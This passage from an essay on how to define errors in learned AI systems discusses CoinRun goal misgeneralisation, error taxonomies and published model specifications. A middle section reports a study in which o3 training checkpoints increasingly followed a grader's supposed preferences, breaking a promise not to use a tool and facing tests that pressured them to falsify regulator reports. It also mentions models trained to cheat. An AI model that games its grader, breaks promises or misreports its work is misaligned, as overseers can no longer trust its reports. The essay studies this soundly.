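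The parts of a neural network are harder to assign functions to, because engineers don't design them individually. Hurshman argued in 2024 that such parts have no functions derived from intentions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the paper, forming the plates was the minerals' function because it contributed to that purpose.

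This explains how a part can have a function that nobody knows about, but it explains less easily how the part can fail to perform that function. A part has a deployment function if it contributes to what the system is for, so a part that has stopped contributing would seem to have no function left. To call it broken, we have to refer to what it used to contribute, or to what other parts of its type contribute, as with the worn gate. CoinRun raises a further difficulty. Any part of the network that responds to the end wall helped the agent reach coins in the training levels. In the test levels, it does the same as before but no longer helps. The system is failing, but it would be odd to say that this part has malfunctioned.

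People can also disagree about what a system is for. The definition mentions designers, deployers and users, but doesn't specify whose purpose counts when a user wants something the designer tried to prevent.

Despite these problems, intention is the more plausible standard for an artefact's errors, because people train models for a purpose. Suppose a farmer wants hens that lay more eggs, so he breeds from the hens with the most eggs in their nests. He may end up with hens that steal eggs. The breeding explains why the hens steal, and we could even say that he has selected them for stealing, but his breeding programme has still failed. He could correct it by counting the eggs each hen lays. Similarly, a model's training history can explain an unwanted behaviour without making it correct.

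### Models that follow the grader

The standards of training and intention are hard to tell apart when a model does what both require. During training, an automated grader often scores a language model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this to an agent that gets the coin by running right. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In the experiment, a belief is information that affects what the model does.

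The researchers couldn't simply tell a model what the grader preferred, because it might disbelieve them or treat the statement as a test. They changed its beliefs by further training instead:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in computer code while the company's leadership preferred double ones.
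2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far the copies' behaviour differed.

If R is the proportion of outputs that have a feature f, the grader is G and the other authority is D, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

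A positive result means that the model's output follows the grader's preference over the second authority's. The second authority is necessary because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might infer that users shared it, and follow it to satisfy them. The documents also never described a model obeying the grader, so the copies had no example of this to imitate.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions of preference. Across 14 coding tests, the average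 tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows the proportion of runs in which the model broke its promise.

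| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The difference was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to regulators.

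Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. It mostly identified the authority they had trained a model to please, although a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They also tried the method on Redwood's two cheating models. On one coding feature, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2 for its original version.

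This is good evidence that the later checkpoints were more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, so a result of zero for another model would be hard to interpret.

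A hardware fault does not plausibly explain these results, because it would have had to make many separately trained copies lean towards the grader, and later checkpoints more strongly than early ones. The relevant difference between the early and late checkpoints is in their weights.

It is less clear which outputs were errors. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership described in the documents wanted the promise kept, it broke its promise 87% of the time. With those preferences reversed, it kept its promise 91% of the time, again against the leadership's wishes. If the standard is what the model had learned about its developers, keeping the promise would be the error in the second case. Keeping it was right by the standard of what OpenAI really wants, but the model apparently did so for a reason that would lead it to do the wrong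 thing if the grader changed.

The training history can't settle what the model's function is either. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that we should expect AIs to have patterns of thought that lead to their own selection. A tendency to do what the developers want and a tendency to do what the grader rewards can both meet this condition. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the same behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. If both tendencies would have earned the same rewards, the rewards don't show which one training selected for.

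### Errors of design, prediction and justification

Buda, Manganini and Primiero's classification of errors in learned systems covers both a model that performs as promised for the wrong reason and an agent that misses the coin. They divide a system into the training data, the training program, and the learned model.

| Kind of error | Where it occurs | Definition | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
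| Design | Training data or training program | The data or settings are inconsistent or incomplete | Every training level has the coin at the right-hand end |
| Prediction | Learned model | The output differs from the true answer | The critic predicts a reward where there is no coin |
| Justification | Learned model | The output rests on a bad reason, even if it is right | The agent gets the coin in training because it runs right |

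Buda and colleagues illustrate errors of justification with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs. The wolves in its training data often stood in snow, and the program had learned to use the background to tell the animals apart. It could classify every test photograph correctly and still have something wrong with it. This category is the most valuable part of their classification, because such a program would have no fault under Piccinini's 2007 definition, which compares the actual output with the correct one. His 2015 definition also requires the right steps, but it doesn't help much because nobody specified the steps.

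As the table shows, all three kinds of error can occur in one case. A gap in the training levels led to a bad reason for moving right, which led to wrong outputs once the coin moved. Choosing one label for the whole sequence loses information. It is more useful to separate the errors an engineer could have found before the agent ran on the new levels, which were the gap in the data and the bad reason, from the wrong outputs, which had not yet occurred.

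Errors of prediction include some that nobody could prevent. Buda and colleagues write the true answer as

Y = F(X) + ε,

where F(X) is the part of the answer that depends on the input X, and ε is the effect of everything that the system can't observe. Suppose that 70% of the animals that look a certain way in a blurred photograph are dogs and the rest are wolves. The best possible program answers "dog" and is wrong 30% of the time. Each wrong answer is false, so it is an error of conclusion in Turing's sense, but the program is doing as well as anyone could ask. Calling it a miscomputation would put it in the same category as the worn gate, although there is nothing to repair.

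### Whether a learned model has a specification

Training determines what a learned model does, but not what it should do. If it determined both, the agent in CoinRun would have been correct when it ran past the coin. Buda and colleagues confuse the two when they argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own because its specification is the output of the training process.

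CoinRun had a functional specification, since its designers stated the goal in a sentence before they trained the agent. But nobody wrote requirements for the agent's parts or chose a procedure for finding coins. In terms of Fresco and Primiero's five levels, the designers did the work at the architect's level, while training replaced most of the work at the next three.

Developers of language models now publish statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*) and uses it in training. It mainly explains why the models should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its statement in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version is based on five values, including honesty and transparency,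 and drops much of the earlier detailed guidance on style.

These documents are specifications for judging error because people wrote them to say what the models ought to do, and a model's output can conflict with them. If a model promises not to use a tool, then uses it and hides this, nobody needs to examine its training data to see that it violated an honesty requirement.

The two companies' instructions nevertheless differ from the truth table for AND, which gives one correct output for each of four inputs, so a machine can check a gate against it. No document could list the correct reply to every message, and both companies rely on the models' judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Two careful readers might disagree about whether a tactful reply was honest enough. Buda and colleagues would be right to say that a learned model has no complete specification. For many outputs,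 there may be no definite answer to whether the model has made an error, though for others the answer is obvious.

The statements also have a limited scope. A specification from October 2026 can't make an earlier model's output an error, any more than a new data sheet can make an old chip defective. The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the standards for a finished product don't suit them. The experiment can show that one stage of training moved the model away from what its developers wanted, which later stages would then have to correct.

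Buda and colleagues reintroduce intentions when they define two further kinds of error. An implementation miscomputation occurs when the data, the training program, the model or its output implements the designer's intention badly. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows. With these definitions, they no longer need to claim that the learned model has no functional specification, because the designer's intention serves as one.

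Buda and colleagues give an example that shows how the two standards can conflict. They asked Microsoft's image generator for a person holding a knife. The four pictures they present show cartoonish characters holding wooden spoons, and one of the characters is a tomato. They attribute this to automatic measures against violent or biased images. Adding "in the kitchen" produced realistic people. The wooden spoons are an error when judged by the user's instruction. But if the designers had decided to accept some unwanted spoons in order to reduce violent pictures, the generator might still have been working as they intended.

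### A fault that becomes learned behaviour

The replication test separates faults from learned behaviour in a finished model. However, it can miss a fault that changed the weights during training, because every fault-free computer will then run the changed weights.

An invented example with a single weight shows how a brief fault can have a lasting effect. Suppose an agent goes to the coin when the weight is near 0 and runs to the right when it is near 10. Both behaviours earn the maximum score in the training levels, and each training step moves the weight halfway to 0 or 10, whichever is nearer.

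| Training run | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound hardware | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Goes to the coin |
| Fault in step 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | Runs past the coin |
| Sound hardware, different start | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | Runs past the coin |

In the second run, a processor returned 6 instead of 2. Every later step was correct, but each took the weight further from where it would have been without the fault. If the processor had returned 3 instead of 6, the later steps would have brought the weight back towards 0, and the fault would have had almost no lasting effect.

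To find out what happened, an engineer has to rerun the training as well as the finished model. She would start from the same weights on sound hardware, use the same levels in the same order, and find that the agent now goes to the coin. For a large language model, this could take thousands of GPUs and several months, although starting from the last checkpoint before the suspected fault could save time. Rounding differences could also produce different weights, so the comparison is convincing only if repeated runs on sound hardware agree with one another.

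Developers normally choose the starting weights at random, and the third run happened to start at 6. It had no fault, yet it produced practically the same agent as the second run. An engineer who had only the two finished agents could not tell which one came from the run with the hardware fault.

The processor that returned 6 made an error by the standard of arithmetic, and would have even if the agent had turned out well. Both agents make an error by the designers' standard when they run past the coin, although a fault affected only one of them. The fault explains how that agent came to behave this way, but the behaviour is wrong because it fails the designers' standard.

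The repairs differ too. Replacing the processor protects the next training run but leaves the finished agent unchanged. The developers could retrain the agent on sound hardware, but if the coin were always at the right-hand end, a new agent might start with the weight at 6 and still run past the coin. Moving some of the coins during training would push the weight towards 0 from either starting point.
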